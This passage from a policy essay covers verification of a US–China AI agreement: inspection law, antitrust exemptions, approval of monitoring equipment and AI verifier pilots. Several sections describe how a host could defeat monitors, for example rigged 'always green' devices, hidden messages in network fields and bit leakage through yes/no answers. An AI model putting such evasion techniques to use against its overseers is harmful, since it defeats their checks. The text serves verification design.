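The missing authority would hold AI verification back more than it has held back the test ban. Seismic waves cross borders, so a station in Canada or Norway can record an explosion in North Korea without North Korea's permission. Earthquakes also gave seismologists constant practice and a peaceful reason to share data. A data centre's records stay inside the building, and companies and armies have strong reasons to keep them secret. Satellites can see large data centres and their cooling equipment, but not what the chips are computing. An AI verification body would therefore mostly need something closer to on-site inspection, which 30 years of preparation for the test ban haven't delivered.

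American and Chinese researchers could still hold trials that require no secret information. Each side could write artificial records of 200 training runs, hide violations in 20 of them and give the set to the other side to analyse. Both would learn how many violations their software missed and how often it raised a false alarm. If that went well, they could move on to real records from old or unimportant training runs, much as the seismologists went from short summaries to full recordings.

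Practice visits would be the next step. Members of the Open Skies treaty flew trial flights over one another's territory for years before it came into force, each time with the host's agreement. The United States and China could hold similar trial visits at a data centre that does no sensitive work. Most American data centres belong to private companies, so a visit to one would need the owner's consent or a law that lets foreign inspectors in without it.

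## Domestic legal powers prepared in advance

The United States was already a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention when it took effect in April 1997, but no American law required private chemical companies to declare their activities or admit international inspectors. Inspections of American industrial sites didn't begin until about May 2000. An AI agreement could stall in the same way, because a promise between governments doesn't by itself oblige the owners of private data centres to admit inspectors.

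According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*, US chemical industry declarations were due in July 1997, but President Clinton didn't sign the implementing act until October 1998. Eight months later he ordered agencies to write the detailed rules. The Commerce Department issued them on 30 December 1999, and companies then needed time to fill in the forms. About half of the three-year delay came after Congress had acted. A government preparing for an AI agreement should therefore draft the regulations and forms along with the law.

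The burden of inspection fell on other countries. The treaty's inspectors had carried out more than 300 industrial inspections elsewhere before they started in the United States, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month* (2000). European governments complained that their countries had received close to 60 per cent of the industry inspections in 1998 (Disarmament Diplomacy). If one party to a two-party AI agreement lacked the necessary law, there would be no third country to inspect instead, and the other party would probably close its own sites until the law was in place.

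Congress could have passed the act at any time after the convention opened for signature in January 1993. Under the act, a judge can issue a warrant for a routine inspection only if the convention is in force for the United States. An AI law could contain the same condition and not apply until an agreement takes effect.

### Entry, records and secrets

A law for AI verification would have to let inspectors enter a data centre, read its records and leave equipment running there. It would also have to protect the owner's trade secrets, allow officials to share findings with a foreign government and, if companies are to slow down together, protect them from competition law. The chemical weapons act covers most of these requirements, but it does not address competition and barely addresses permanent equipment.

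Under the warrant rules in the U.S. Code, officials must ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason or none. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials can get an administrative warrant without evidence of wrongdoing. They must swear that the treaty covers the site and that the treaty body chose it by the agreed method, which is random selection for the less dangerous chemicals. A challenge inspection, which another treaty member demands, requires a criminal warrant and probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

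Because of that distinction, inspectors might be unable to enter a site flagged by an AI verifier unless the owner agreed. Fewer than one flag in ten was correct in the earlier example, and a judge might well decide that such a flag falls short of probable cause. An AI law could instead treat these visits as routine inspections, if the courts accepted that. It would also need to allow many more of them than the chemical act, which permits only 20 a year across all American sites in the less dangerous categories. The example's ten false alarms a month would use up that quota in two months.

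Once inside, chemical inspectors can examine any records, processes or controls that bear on compliance, but the inspection procedures in the U.S. Code exclude pricing, personnel and research data unless the convention requires them. These exclusions remove little useful evidence at a chemical plant. The records of an AI training run are research data, however, so an AI law that copied the list could exclude the main evidence. The act also forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. Under a similar rule for AI, any computer used to check an American company's work by re-running it would have to be in the United States.

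The act protects companies' secrets quite strongly. The public can't obtain confidential business information under the freedom of information law. Under the U.S. Code, officials and international inspectors who leak it face up to five years in prison, and a company can sue the American government if an inspector takes its secrets. Once the company has made an initial case, the government must disprove it. Foreigners responsible for a leak face at least ten years of sanctions. Compensation might be enough for a stolen chemical process, but it would do little to repair the damage if a rival state obtained the trained parameters of an advanced AI model.

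Officials may still give confidential information to the treaty body and other member states, within the convention's secrecy rules. An AI law would need to permit similar sharing and make an exception to export controls, because showing a foreign inspector controlled chip technology can count as an export even in the United States. China would also have to change or waive rules. Its 2021 Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval.

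The clause that most damages verification in the US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the President refuse any inspection that he decides may threaten national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that supporters of the convention called this clause and the ban on exporting samples "treaty-breaking". Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Congress Finally Approves CWC Implementation Measures* reported concern that other states would copy the American exemptions. In an AI agreement, the same exception could cover many important sites, since large cloud companies also sell computing to armed forces and intelligence agencies. A narrower clause could let the President keep inspectors out only if the site's chips stay switched off.

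### Equipment that stays in the building

Warrants under the chemical act state when an inspection starts and ends, which suits a visit but not a sensor that must run for years. A separate power to install equipment would be expensive to use. In 1982 the US Supreme Court ruled that New York had taken property by making landlords accept small cable-television installations on their buildings, and that the owners were entitled to compensation. Congress could require companies to accept network taps or sensors, but it would have to set aside money to compensate them, including for any computing time they lose.

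Officials might be able to avoid this by making acceptance of the equipment a condition of federal contracts, which most large cloud companies want. The chemical act prevents this for its own inspections by forbidding the government to make anyone waive a constitutional right in return for a contract or benefit. Lawmakers who copied the act for AI would have to decide whether to keep that clause, which protects companies from pressure but also rules out what may be the quickest way to get equipment installed.

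### Letting competitors act together

If three AI companies agreed among themselves to stop training for a month, they could face prosecution as a cartel. American law can already protect some agreements of this kind. The Federal Trade Commission describes section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 as a limited antitrust exemption for voluntary agreements that solve production and distribution problems in national defense, such as an agreement to provide ships in a military emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020), "national defense" includes preparing for national emergencies.

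The text in the U.S. Code sets out the procedure:

1. The President, or a senior official acting for him, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes, and consults industry.
2. Companies develop the agreement at meetings with the competition authorities. Officials announce each meeting at least seven days ahead and keep a full transcript.
3. The official in charge certifies that the agreement is necessary, and the Attorney General finds that nothing less harmful to competition would do.
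4. The agreement lasts five years and officials can renew it. They supervise it throughout, and can change or end it at any time.

A company that is later sued or prosecuted can defend itself by proving that it acted within the agreement. The defence fails if the company acted in order to break competition law.

When the COVID-19 pandemic began, the statute was 70 years old, but the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had no pandemic agreement ready to activate. FEMA's *Meeting To Develop Pandemic Response; Voluntary Agreement* (2020) invited companies to begin developing one on 21 May 2020, well into the emergency. FEMA completed the agreement on 17 August and the first plan for carrying it out on 7 December, 200 days after that first meeting (FEMA, 2020). It was a standby agreement because it covered any pandemic until August 2025 and companies could join at any time. However, FEMA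 explains that they could also leave at any time, so the agreement did not guarantee their help when needed.

Few agencies have prepared agreements like these. GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, found that among the agencies it examined, only FEMA had set up a new one since 2018.

The US government could begin an AI agreement now under section 708 of the Defense Production Act. The section is permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), although most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. But lawmakers wrote section 708 to help companies produce and distribute goods, and a court might doubt that it covers an agreement to stop producing something. The section also offers no defence against European or Chinese competition law.

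Congress dealt with a related problem in the 1970s, when it made a separate provision for oil companies' voluntary agreements under the International Energy Program, which commits oil-importing countries to share supplies in a severe shortage. According to notes in the U.S. Code, this provision replaced section 708 for such agreements. A similar law for AI could name the international agreement and expressly allow companies to pause together when that agreement requires them to.

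### What "Radical Optionality" would add

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid restrictive AI rules for now and build the capacity to regulate well later. They think that AI could bring a change as great as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, but that nobody knows what form its benefits and dangers will take. Because AI is so important militarily, it will need some oversight, and the staff, information and legal authority for that take years to assemble. They would spend almost without limit on this preparation and accept a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money on any one measure, as long as it doesn't hold back innovation.

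Most of their proposals concern American and European regulation, but several would also help an international verification system.

| Proposal | Use in verification | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports to a federal agency | A record to compare with inspectors' findings | Data on where chips are and what they do |
| Audits of companies' safety plans | Experienced auditors and secure ways to handle data | A foreign party's right to check the audit |
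| Protection for whistleblowers who report serious dangers | A chance of exposing a hidden training run | Protection for reports to an international body |
| Antitrust safe harbours for sharing safety information | Companies can compare tests and warnings | Permission to pause together |
| Secure sharing between allied governments | Practice in handling another country's secrets | Rules for sharing with a rival |
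| Legal definitions that an agency can update | Domestic law can follow changes in a technical annex | Limits on what the agency may change alone |

The reporting proposal would add little work for companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that under a rule the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. Officials abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on. Some conservatives had also objected that the rule relied on the Defense Production Act. A reporting duty passed by Congress would have been harder to remove, and a foreign government would have had more reason to rely on it.

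A fast procedure for changing an annex achieves little if domestic law keeps the old definitions. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its R1 system. If an American statute fixed its limit in the same way, the government could accept a tighter international limit but could not enforce it until Congress acted.

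Winter and Bullock propose a programme that would give officials better information and more expertise, but not the right to enter data centres or install monitoring equipment, which are the powers private owners are most likely to resist. They also think a treaty banning frontier AI development would be bad policy and has no realistic chance of becoming law soon.

### Powers that already exist

The European Union has gone further by giving its AI Office the power to evaluate general-purpose models, which the office has been able to enforce since August 2026. The office can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, and can request access to a model through its software interface or to its source code. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law also lets the EU exchange confidential information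 with foreign regulators if they have agreed to protect it. However, the law doesn't cover military systems, and testing a model can't show whether a data centre is secretly training another one.

In the United States, California and New York have passed laws that make AI developers publish their plans for preventing catastrophic harm, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. The audits could train people and produce records that a federal verification office would later need. But a state can't make a treaty, and it needs the consent of Congress for an agreement with a foreign power.

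Congress could also override the state laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a larger bill. Winter and Bullock recommend that Congress override a type of state law only after it has decided on a federal approach to the same problem. That order makes sense for verification too, because overriding Illinois's law first could leave the country with no audit requirement.

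### The risk of abuse

Chatham House proposes automatic emergency powers that would let officials quickly demand data on reasonable grounds, temporarily restrict an AI system's operation and open international crisis channels. Courts would set limits on these powers, and strict transparency rules would apply.

Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out broader emergency powers. They point to the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic. The government seemed to them to be misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its lawful position in a contract negotiation. The measures it took or threatened included cutting the company out of defence supply chains and forcing it to change a model. They admit that a government might need the same measures in a real emergency.

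Verification can avoid part of this disagreement because inspectors can enter buildings and read records under ordinary law, with a warrant. Only an order to stop training needs something like an emergency power. Critics may still object that a government with more regulatory power will look for reasons to use it. Bullock (2026) concedes that he can't rule out abuse, but expects companies to benefit from competent, targeted regulation if the public suddenly demands action. He and Winter also reply that their proposals are mostly for gathering information and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. This reply is weaker for verification, which needs more intrusive powers, and an elected president may be the one abusing them.

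The chemical weapons act has more specific safeguards, but with some gaps. It keeps environmental and workplace-safety officials off the inspection teams so that a treaty inspection doesn't turn into a general search for violations. But it lets officials share confidential information with other agencies to enforce any other law. An AI law could forbid this except for serious crimes. Warrant hearings normally take place without the company, so an AI law could give it a prompt hearing afterwards, which would not delay the inspection.

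Time limits are another safeguard. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would stop the President from using Defense Production Act powers to control a civilian market for more than a year. The President could extend this by up to 180 days, but only by personally reporting to Congress that national defence required it. A similar limit would suit an order to stop training AI models.

It would suit inspection powers much less well. In December 2025 Congress extended most of the Defense Production Act by only eight months, to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). If the right to enter data centres depended on such short renewals, China would have to wonder every few months whether its inspectors were about to lose access to American sites. Congress could instead make the inspection powers last as long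 as the international agreement and end automatically if either side withdraws.

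## How rival states approve monitoring equipment

Even if a law lets inspectors leave a sensor in a data centre, neither government will rely on the sensor until its own engineers have approved it. Approval therefore involves two checks. Certification assures the host that the equipment is safe and reveals only what the parties agreed to share. Authentication assures the inspecting party that the equipment measures correctly and that nobody has tampered with it. *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (2001) describes authentication as including a search for hidden features that would let the wrong material pass.

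Arrangements that reassure one side tend to worry the other. A host would like to build and operate the device itself, then erase its memory. But a host with that much control could build "a machine that always gives you a green light", as the Princeton physicist Alexander Glaser puts it in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019). The inspecting party would rather bring its own device and take it home for examination, but the host would then worry about what was still in the memory.

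Most experience with how rival states approve monitoring equipment comes from nuclear arms control. Under New START, inspectors counted warheads indirectly, through the missiles and bombers that carry them (Göttsche and Kirchner, 2014). To check a warhead itself, they would have to measure its radiation, which can reveal its design.

### From specification to re-approval

No warhead-measuring device has yet completed an approval process under a treaty, but weapons laboratories have worked out most of the procedure. It would run roughly as follows.

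1. Both sides write a joint specification of what the device will measure, what it may display and which tests it must pass. Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues (2001), in *Authentication Procedures*, consider the initial design the most important factor, because early choices can make authentication fairly easy or very difficult.
2. The builder discloses the whole design. Geelhood (2001), in *Design Guidelines for Authentication*, asks for the source code, the build instructions and copies of the compilers, which are the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. The software should have no unnecessary functions, since engineers would have to check those too.
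3. The host, or both sides together, build several identical units.
4. The host certifies all of them. Its engineers look for radio signals, sounds or electrical traces that could carry secrets out.
5. Inspectors pick some units at random for use and others to take home and dismantle.
6. The parties seal the units they will use and keep them in joint custody. In a 2009 exercise that Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe, inspectors put glitter in the adhesive on each seal and photographed the random pattern, so that they would notice a replacement.
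7. Before measuring anything secret, the device has to give the right answers for known radioactive sources.
8. After a repair, a new part or a software change, engineers repeat the review and the tests.

Both sides want to be the last to examine the device, and random selection addresses this conflict. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) proposes a sequence in which the host finishes its checks first, without knowing which units the inspectors will choose at random. The inspectors never have to open the unit that measures the secret object, because they can take apart an identical one at home.

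Suppose the host supplies *n* units and has altered *m* of them. The inspectors choose one for use and dismantle *d* others, and they always recognise an altered unit. The chance that they use an altered unit without finding out is

$$P = \frac{m}{n} \times \frac{\binom{n-m}{d}}{\binom{n-1}{d}}$$

If inspectors dismantle one of ten units, the host does best by altering five. It then rigs the measurement undetected 28 per cent of the time and is caught half the time. If inspectors dismantle three, the host does best by altering two, and its chance of success falls to 13 per cent, odds that few governments would accept for one rigged measurement.

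The weak point of random selection is its assumption that inspectors will always recognise an altered unit. A modern chip has billions of transistors, and a few changed ones would be very hard to find. Random selection also can't reveal a flaw that the host has hidden in the shared design, because every unit would have it. Researchers are still working on better tests. *Using Fuzz Testing to Detect Software Tampering*, a project at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, feeds equipment large numbers of random inputs to look for behaviour that an untampered device wouldn't show. In January 2026, the team published a preprint on testing radiation detectors this way.

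### The Trilateral Initiative

Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA made the most serious attempt to develop equipment of this kind. The two countries had plutonium from dismantled warheads that they might place permanently under international inspection, but many of the pieces still had secret shapes and compositions. Converting the pieces before inspection would have taken decades. Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, expected processing and irradiating 34 tonnes from each country to take about 20 years. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, reports that the partners considered every measurement method the agency used and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

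They chose instead to check three attributes of a sealed container's contents:

- whether it held plutonium
- whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as it is in weapons-grade material
- whether the mass of plutonium was above an agreed threshold.

Detectors would count the neutrons and gamma rays coming from the container. Computers in a shielded cabinet would calculate the isotope ratio and the mass, compare them with the limits and report only yes or no. This system is called an information barrier, a combination of hardware and procedures that keeps measurements secret and releases only a simple, agreed answer.

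*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes how the design would protect the data. The computers had no hard drives. They ran programs from chips that nobody could rewrite and held measurements only in memory that loses its contents without power. A separate "security watchdog" would cut the power if anyone opened the cabinet during a secret measurement. The few cables through the barrier carried signals in one direction only.

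The engineers also addressed the inspectors' fear that the machine might be rigged. Inspectors could see all the data and check the results in the system's open mode, used for non-secret material, but saw only the answer in secure mode. The circuits that switched between modes had no direct line to the measuring computers. This kept the computers from detecting which mode was on, so they couldn't be rigged to give correct results only when inspectors could check them.

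American engineers demonstrated a first prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999. The following summer, outside the initiative but with many of the same experts, they showed a second, which measured six attributes at once. Both had intermittent faults that occurred only in secure mode. Because secure mode concealed all diagnostic information, the engineers spent a long time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host a private display of error codes. The inspectors, unable to see this display, would have had to trust that the host couldn't also use it to interfere with the machine.

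The inspectors also had no fully suitable samples for testing the system. They needed plutonium they had measured themselves, but the material most like the secret pieces was secret too. The partners planned to produce reference pieces that would pass or fail each attribute. Langner and colleagues also proposed an electronic simulator that would imitate a detector's pulses, so that inspectors could test the system without relying on the host's samples.

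By the end of 2001, the partners were arranging contracts to build the first system for use at a particular site, and the model agreement that would govern inspections was in its ninth draft. *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014) counts 98 meetings and other joint events over six years. Yet no one used the system to inspect warhead plutonium. Neither government had made a legal commitment, and they hadn't settled which material to submit, how to pay for the inspections, or what the mass threshold would be. Since 1996, the United States had had four energy secretaries and Russia three atomic energy ministers, and in 2002 the two governments let the project end. Scientists kept working on the design and demonstrated a working prototype in 2009, but there was no inspection agreement under which to use it.

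The failure was mainly political, though the equipment wasn't ready either. Each device had to come from the country where inspectors would use it, and that country would certify it. This ruled out the IAEA's normal way of authenticating equipment, a task Shea called the agency's most challenging. Nobody knows whether the agency would have accepted a machine built in Russia for use on Russian plutonium.

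### A barrier that two countries designed together

In 2007, Britain and Norway began jointly designing a small, battery-powered information barrier, the first such project between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. British engineers built one prototype and Norwegian engineers built another from the same plans. A green light meant that the declared radioactive material was present, and a red light meant that there was none or too little. The device then deleted its data. The two countries considered joint design essential because inspectors would see only the light.

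Britain and Norway tested two prototype information barriers in Norway in June 2009, in an exercise about dismantling a mock bomb that contained cobalt-60 instead of plutonium. To avoid spreading weapon secrets, the countries swapped roles, so Norway played the nuclear power and Britain sent the inspectors. The barriers worked, but the participants skipped the hardest step by assuming that everyone had already authenticated the equipment the host supplied.

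The design made part of that step easier. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and could examine the one it removed. Afterwards, they might examine every module except the one that processed the data, which is the one a dishonest host would most want to alter.

The next exercise was at the British nuclear weapons laboratory in December 2010. The host would supply and operate the equipment, and in return it accepted random selection and confirmatory inspection, according to a presentation by the UK government (2012). But for security reasons it wouldn't explain how it had built the weapon containers, so the inspectors couldn't tell how well the seals or the detector would work on them, or whether the host could deceive the detector. They never settled on an inspection plan. Even a perfect device might not have solved the problem, because the inspectors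 also needed to know about the container and the room.

Norway and Britain went on to test the barrier on real plutonium. In 2012 they measured samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland, with European inspectors present. They then improved the analysis and tested it in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples. They also wrote the software twice, once in a high-level programming language and once in a language much closer to machine code, to find out which version was easier to authenticate.

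Eight years into their joint project, Norway and the United Kingdom still called their information barrier a research tool in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). They had also become more sceptical of all-purpose equipment. The inspection procedure determines how a host might cheat, so engineers can't work out what authentication must guard against until they know the procedure.

### Processors from before anyone had a reason to tamper

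*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that 30 years of research had produced no information barrier that both a host and an inspector would accept, because neither could fully trust the electronics. Kütt and Glaser built their own information barrier around an Apple IIe home computer, whose 6502 processor was designed in the 1970s. Chipmakers then would not have planted a flaw to defeat an inspection system that didn't exist yet. The chip also has only 4,237 transistors, and hobbyists have mapped every one of them.

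Their device compares an object's radiation with a template, a recording from an object that both sides accept as genuine. Inspectors might get one by choosing a warhead at random from a deployed missile. The computer counts gamma rays in 12 energy ranges, or bins, and calculates

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{(M_i - T_i)^2}{T_i}$$

where *Mᵢ* is the count from the object in bin *i* and *Tᵢ* is the template's count. A low total means that the two match. Kütt and Glaser made 150 measurements of a cobalt-60 source, which stood in for a genuine warhead, and 150 with a weak caesium-137 source added to represent a fake. Each took two to three minutes, and the scores for the two were clearly separate. They set the pass mark at 100 arbitrarily and expected governments to negotiate the real one.

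Using an old processor still leaves a host some ways to cheat. The computer needed two new circuit boards, one with a modern power supply, and a host could tamper with either board. Manufacturers still make the 6502, so a host could also pass off a new chip as an old one. Kütt and Glaser suggest comparing chips with the original design under an X-ray microscope, or checking their age. The template is also a problem because it contains secret information that someone has to store between inspections.

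The approach is also of little direct use in a data centre. The Apple typically handled about 2,000 gamma rays a second, while equipment that records a data centre's traffic must handle billions of bits a second. An old, simple chip might still be able to control a seal or display the final yes-or-no result.

### From film to digital under Open Skies

Lasting agreements must also deal with equipment going out of date. The Open Skies treaty of 1992 allowed observation aircraft to carry ordinary cameras, video cameras, infrared scanners and radar, and it limited how much detail each could record. For cameras the limit was 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck. Before a country flew missions with a new type of aircraft, other members could send experts to examine its sensors and test them over ground targets. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft again before a flight,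 or insist on supplying its own.

The negotiators of the Open Skies Treaty had film cameras in mind when they limited image resolution to 30 centimetres. As manufacturers abandoned film, members had to work out how to apply the limit to digital cameras, and changes to the sensor rules required consensus. By 2014 Russia had an aircraft with a digital camera for the others to approve, and the United States agreed only after some hesitation. In February 2016 Russia asked to use digital cameras on flights over the United States. The resolution limit still applied, but American military officials argued that digital images would be easier to process, so Russia would learn more from them than from film. They were probably right, and a limit on resolution alone did not address that advantage.

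In September 2018, experts from more than 20 countries met near Moscow to examine a new Russian aircraft, the Tu-214ON, for use under the Open Skies Treaty. On 12 September the American delegation refused to sign the certificate, and Russian officials complained that it gave no technical reason. The United States reversed its decision on 18 September. The six-day delay disrupted no regular flights, because a separate dispute between Russia and Georgia had already stopped them that year. But the approval came 26 years after the treaty was signed, and American aircraft were still using film. The United States left the treaty in November 2020 and Russia followed in December 2021, so the new aircraft could be used under it for only about three years.

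The measurable limit may have helped to end the dispute quickly, because experts could determine whether the cameras exceeded it. An AI agreement could set similar limits for its sensors, such as the smallest change in power draw that a meter may record. To avoid another argument like the one over digital images, the agreement should also specify what the parties may do with the data.

### The chemical weapons inspectors' list

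The Chemical Weapons Convention gives hosts much less room to refuse equipment. Inspectors can bring any item they need from a list that member governments have approved. The members adopted the first list in May 1997, soon after the convention took effect.

To add an item of equipment, the staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) describe what it does and set its technical specifications, taking account of safety at the sites where inspectors would use it. Member governments then consider and approve the proposal. The OPCW buys the equipment, calibrates it, protects it against tampering and keeps it in its custody. It also attaches documents and markings that identify each item as approved.

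When inspectors arrive, the host can check that each item has its papers and matches the approved description. It can turn away an item that fails either check, but it can't reopen the question of whether inspectors should have that kind of equipment. Governments have to raise any doubts before the list changes, when no particular site is under suspicion.

The inspectors' main laboratory instrument, a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer, has a kind of information barrier of its own. It separates and identifies the chemicals in a sample, which could expose a company's commercial secrets. In "blinded" mode, the software reports only chemicals that match an approved library, so it can't report a dangerous chemical that is missing from the library. Governments can be slow to agree on what belongs on such lists. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in England in March 2018, the convention's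 own schedules of chemicals did not include agents of that type until June 2020.

Two features of the OPCW system would be hard to copy in an agreement between the United States and China. A neutral organisation owns the equipment, so inspectors don't have to authenticate host-built devices. Inspectors also take most of the equipment with them when they leave, whereas a data-centre sensor would stay in the host's building for years. Even if the two governments had to authenticate every unit, an approved list would save them from arguing over the type of device at each site.

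### What can be settled before a device exists

| Question | Can the parties settle it in advance? | What limits an early answer |
|---|---|---|
| What may the device display? | Yes | The parties must also limit how often inspectors can ask |
| How will engineers test it? | Mostly | They may lack realistic samples |
| How many errors are acceptable? | Yes, as a target | Nobody knows yet whether a device can meet it |
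| Who builds, selects, seals and stores the units? | Yes | Sites differ |
| What happens after a repair or update? | Yes | Urgent repairs may need an exception |
| Does the actual design contain a leak or a hidden switch? | No | Engineers need the finished circuits and code |
| Will it work safely in this building? | No | The host must reveal enough about the building |

Even a device that answers only yes or no can reveal an object's approximate mass if inspectors can choose a new mass threshold for each measurement. Each answer could halve the range of possible masses, so ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width (2¹⁰ is 1,024). The parties should therefore fix the threshold, or at least limit how often inspectors can change it. They could agree on that rule long before they had a device.

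They could also agree on error limits early, because both sides want few errors. A false alarm could lead to an accusation against an honest host, and a missed violation defeats the purpose of the inspection. But engineers might later find that no device can meet the limits without collecting more data than the host allows. Someone would then have to choose between accepting more errors and allowing more access, and the parties might as well agree beforehand on who that will be.

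A test method is harder to complete in advance, as the search for plutonium samples showed. AI has an advantage here because engineers can run harmless training jobs and record exactly what the chips did. They could build a shared set of test cases before anyone finished a sensor. Harack and colleagues envisage purpose-built devices that send data to a data centre both sides trust. The software there, including any AI verifier, would need separate approval.

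The earlier estimate of four months to review the finished design now looks optimistic for two rivals. Britain and Norway are allies, and after eight years they still had only a research tool, although they worked on a small scale and without a deadline. If the final review took 12 months instead of four, the total time with preparation in the example would rise from 12 months to 20. Governments could shorten the review by letting both sides' engineers examine the unfinished design, so that they found most of the problems while the builders could still fix them easily.

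## Acceptance criteria for AI verifiers and mediators

Equipment is harder to approve when it includes an AI system. Engineers can take a radiation detector apart to work out what it will do, but nobody can work out what a model with billions of parameters will do by inspecting its parts. Rival governments could still agree now on what an AI verifier or mediator must achieve, what it may disclose and how they would test it.

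### Three systems to approve

In data-centre verification, the host declares what its chips have been doing and the inspecting party checks a sample. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) describes a version meant to work even if neither government trusts the other's hardware.

1. The host keeps a log of the jobs its chips run.
2. Devices called network taps read the traffic between the chips and the outside world. They turn each piece into a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data but doesn't reveal the contents. The inspecting party gets the hashes and the host keeps the data.
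3. Later, the inspecting party picks hashes at random. The host must put the matching data into a sealed cluster of computers inside its own building.
4. The cluster runs those jobs again, compares the results with the log and checks whether the rules allowed them.
5. The host, the inspecting party and a third party each supply computers for the cluster, and these must all reach the same answer before any result leaves it.

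A host that can't produce matching data fails the check outright. If the rerun gives a different result, or the computers' results don't match each other, investigators have to find out why.

The taps are the part most like ordinary monitoring equipment. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a glass splitter gives each side an identical copy of whatever the tap sends, so the host can confirm that the tap sends only hashes. A host could also hide messages in network traffic fields that can hold arbitrary numbers, so the device overwrites those fields with random numbers that both sides help to generate. A small team could probably build a demonstration device in a few months, but the design still needs testing in hardware.

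The sealed cluster is harder to approve because it has to run complex programs. Deciding whether a model's users were planning a cyberattack takes judgement, unlike checking that the model is on an approved list. Cankaya suggests AI inspectors for questions like this and thinks the hardest violation to catch is a host secretly using an approved model for a forbidden purpose.

An AI auditor would do similar work on a company's or government's confidential files. Cankaya describes a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which the auditor may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each reply discloses at most two bits (log₂ 4 = 2), so 100 replies disclose at most 200 bits, about as much as 25 typed characters. That is enough to reveal a typical encryption key, so the parties have to agree on the questions as well as the number of replies.

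The auditor's conclusions also depend on which files it receives. A host could rewrite its records once it knew the questions, so it should hand over hashes of all its files beforehand. This would expose later changes, though not files that the host left out from the start.

Neither side has to accept an AI mediator's proposal, so a bad proposal does less direct damage than a wrong audit result. The main risks are that the mediator leaks one side's secrets to the other or consistently favours one side.

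### What the pilots have shown so far

Most published results concern single components. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's one-rack pilot, which combines network taps with DiFR, a statistical method for checking whether a model produced a given output. Amodo is still building the pilot.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight H100 chips each. Lucid wants to verify where the chips are, how their owner uses them and which model they are running. The government-funded red team doesn't show Lucid its test plan in advance. Lucid has given itself 18 months and set four targets:

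- estimate computing from power use to within 10 per cent of H100 benchmarks
- detect any unauthorised change in the chips' location
- detect network traffic above approved levels
- fix every serious vulnerability that the tests reveal.

The first target is reasonable for a pilot but could be far too loose for a treaty. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a 10 per cent error is 10,000 chips. Running at a typical 40 per cent of their maximum speed, those chips would take about three days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit on training runs in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Power readings alone wouldn't be enough to detect such a run, though a cheater would also have to get past the other checks.

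Lucid Computing admits that its system isn't good enough for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale it to 100,000 chips. It also cites a status report by Amodo on verification by rerunning jobs. The report found significant progress on the algorithms but rated the security of the checking servers, the installation of network taps and physical security not on track. Nobody had started trying to break the rerunning systems.

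Other teams have tested parts of the design. Hausenloy and Li, whose work Cankaya reviews, built an AI inspector that uses readings such as power, memory and temperature to judge whether chips are training a model or running one. Another group built a system for zero-knowledge proofs, which let a host prove mathematically that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data. The system took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) through a fairly small model. At that speed, 3,000 checks would take 28 such chips a day, which is affordable, but leading models are many times larger.

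*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, reports that many verification methods aren't yet ready for use at scale. The secure features of today's chips generally can't handle the largest models. But proving which version of a model is running looked achievable with current methods, and AI companies have their own reason to want this, because it would reveal tampering by insiders.

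At a workshop in Berkeley, about 40 researchers and representatives of companies and think tanks mostly agreed on a minimum design very similar to Cankaya's. The design includes declared workloads, devices that engineers can add to existing data centres, and a checking cluster that can release very little information. The participants knew of almost no one in mainland China who worked on treaty verification. A common architecture chosen without Chinese engineers may need a lot of renegotiation later.

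### Evidence on AI mediators

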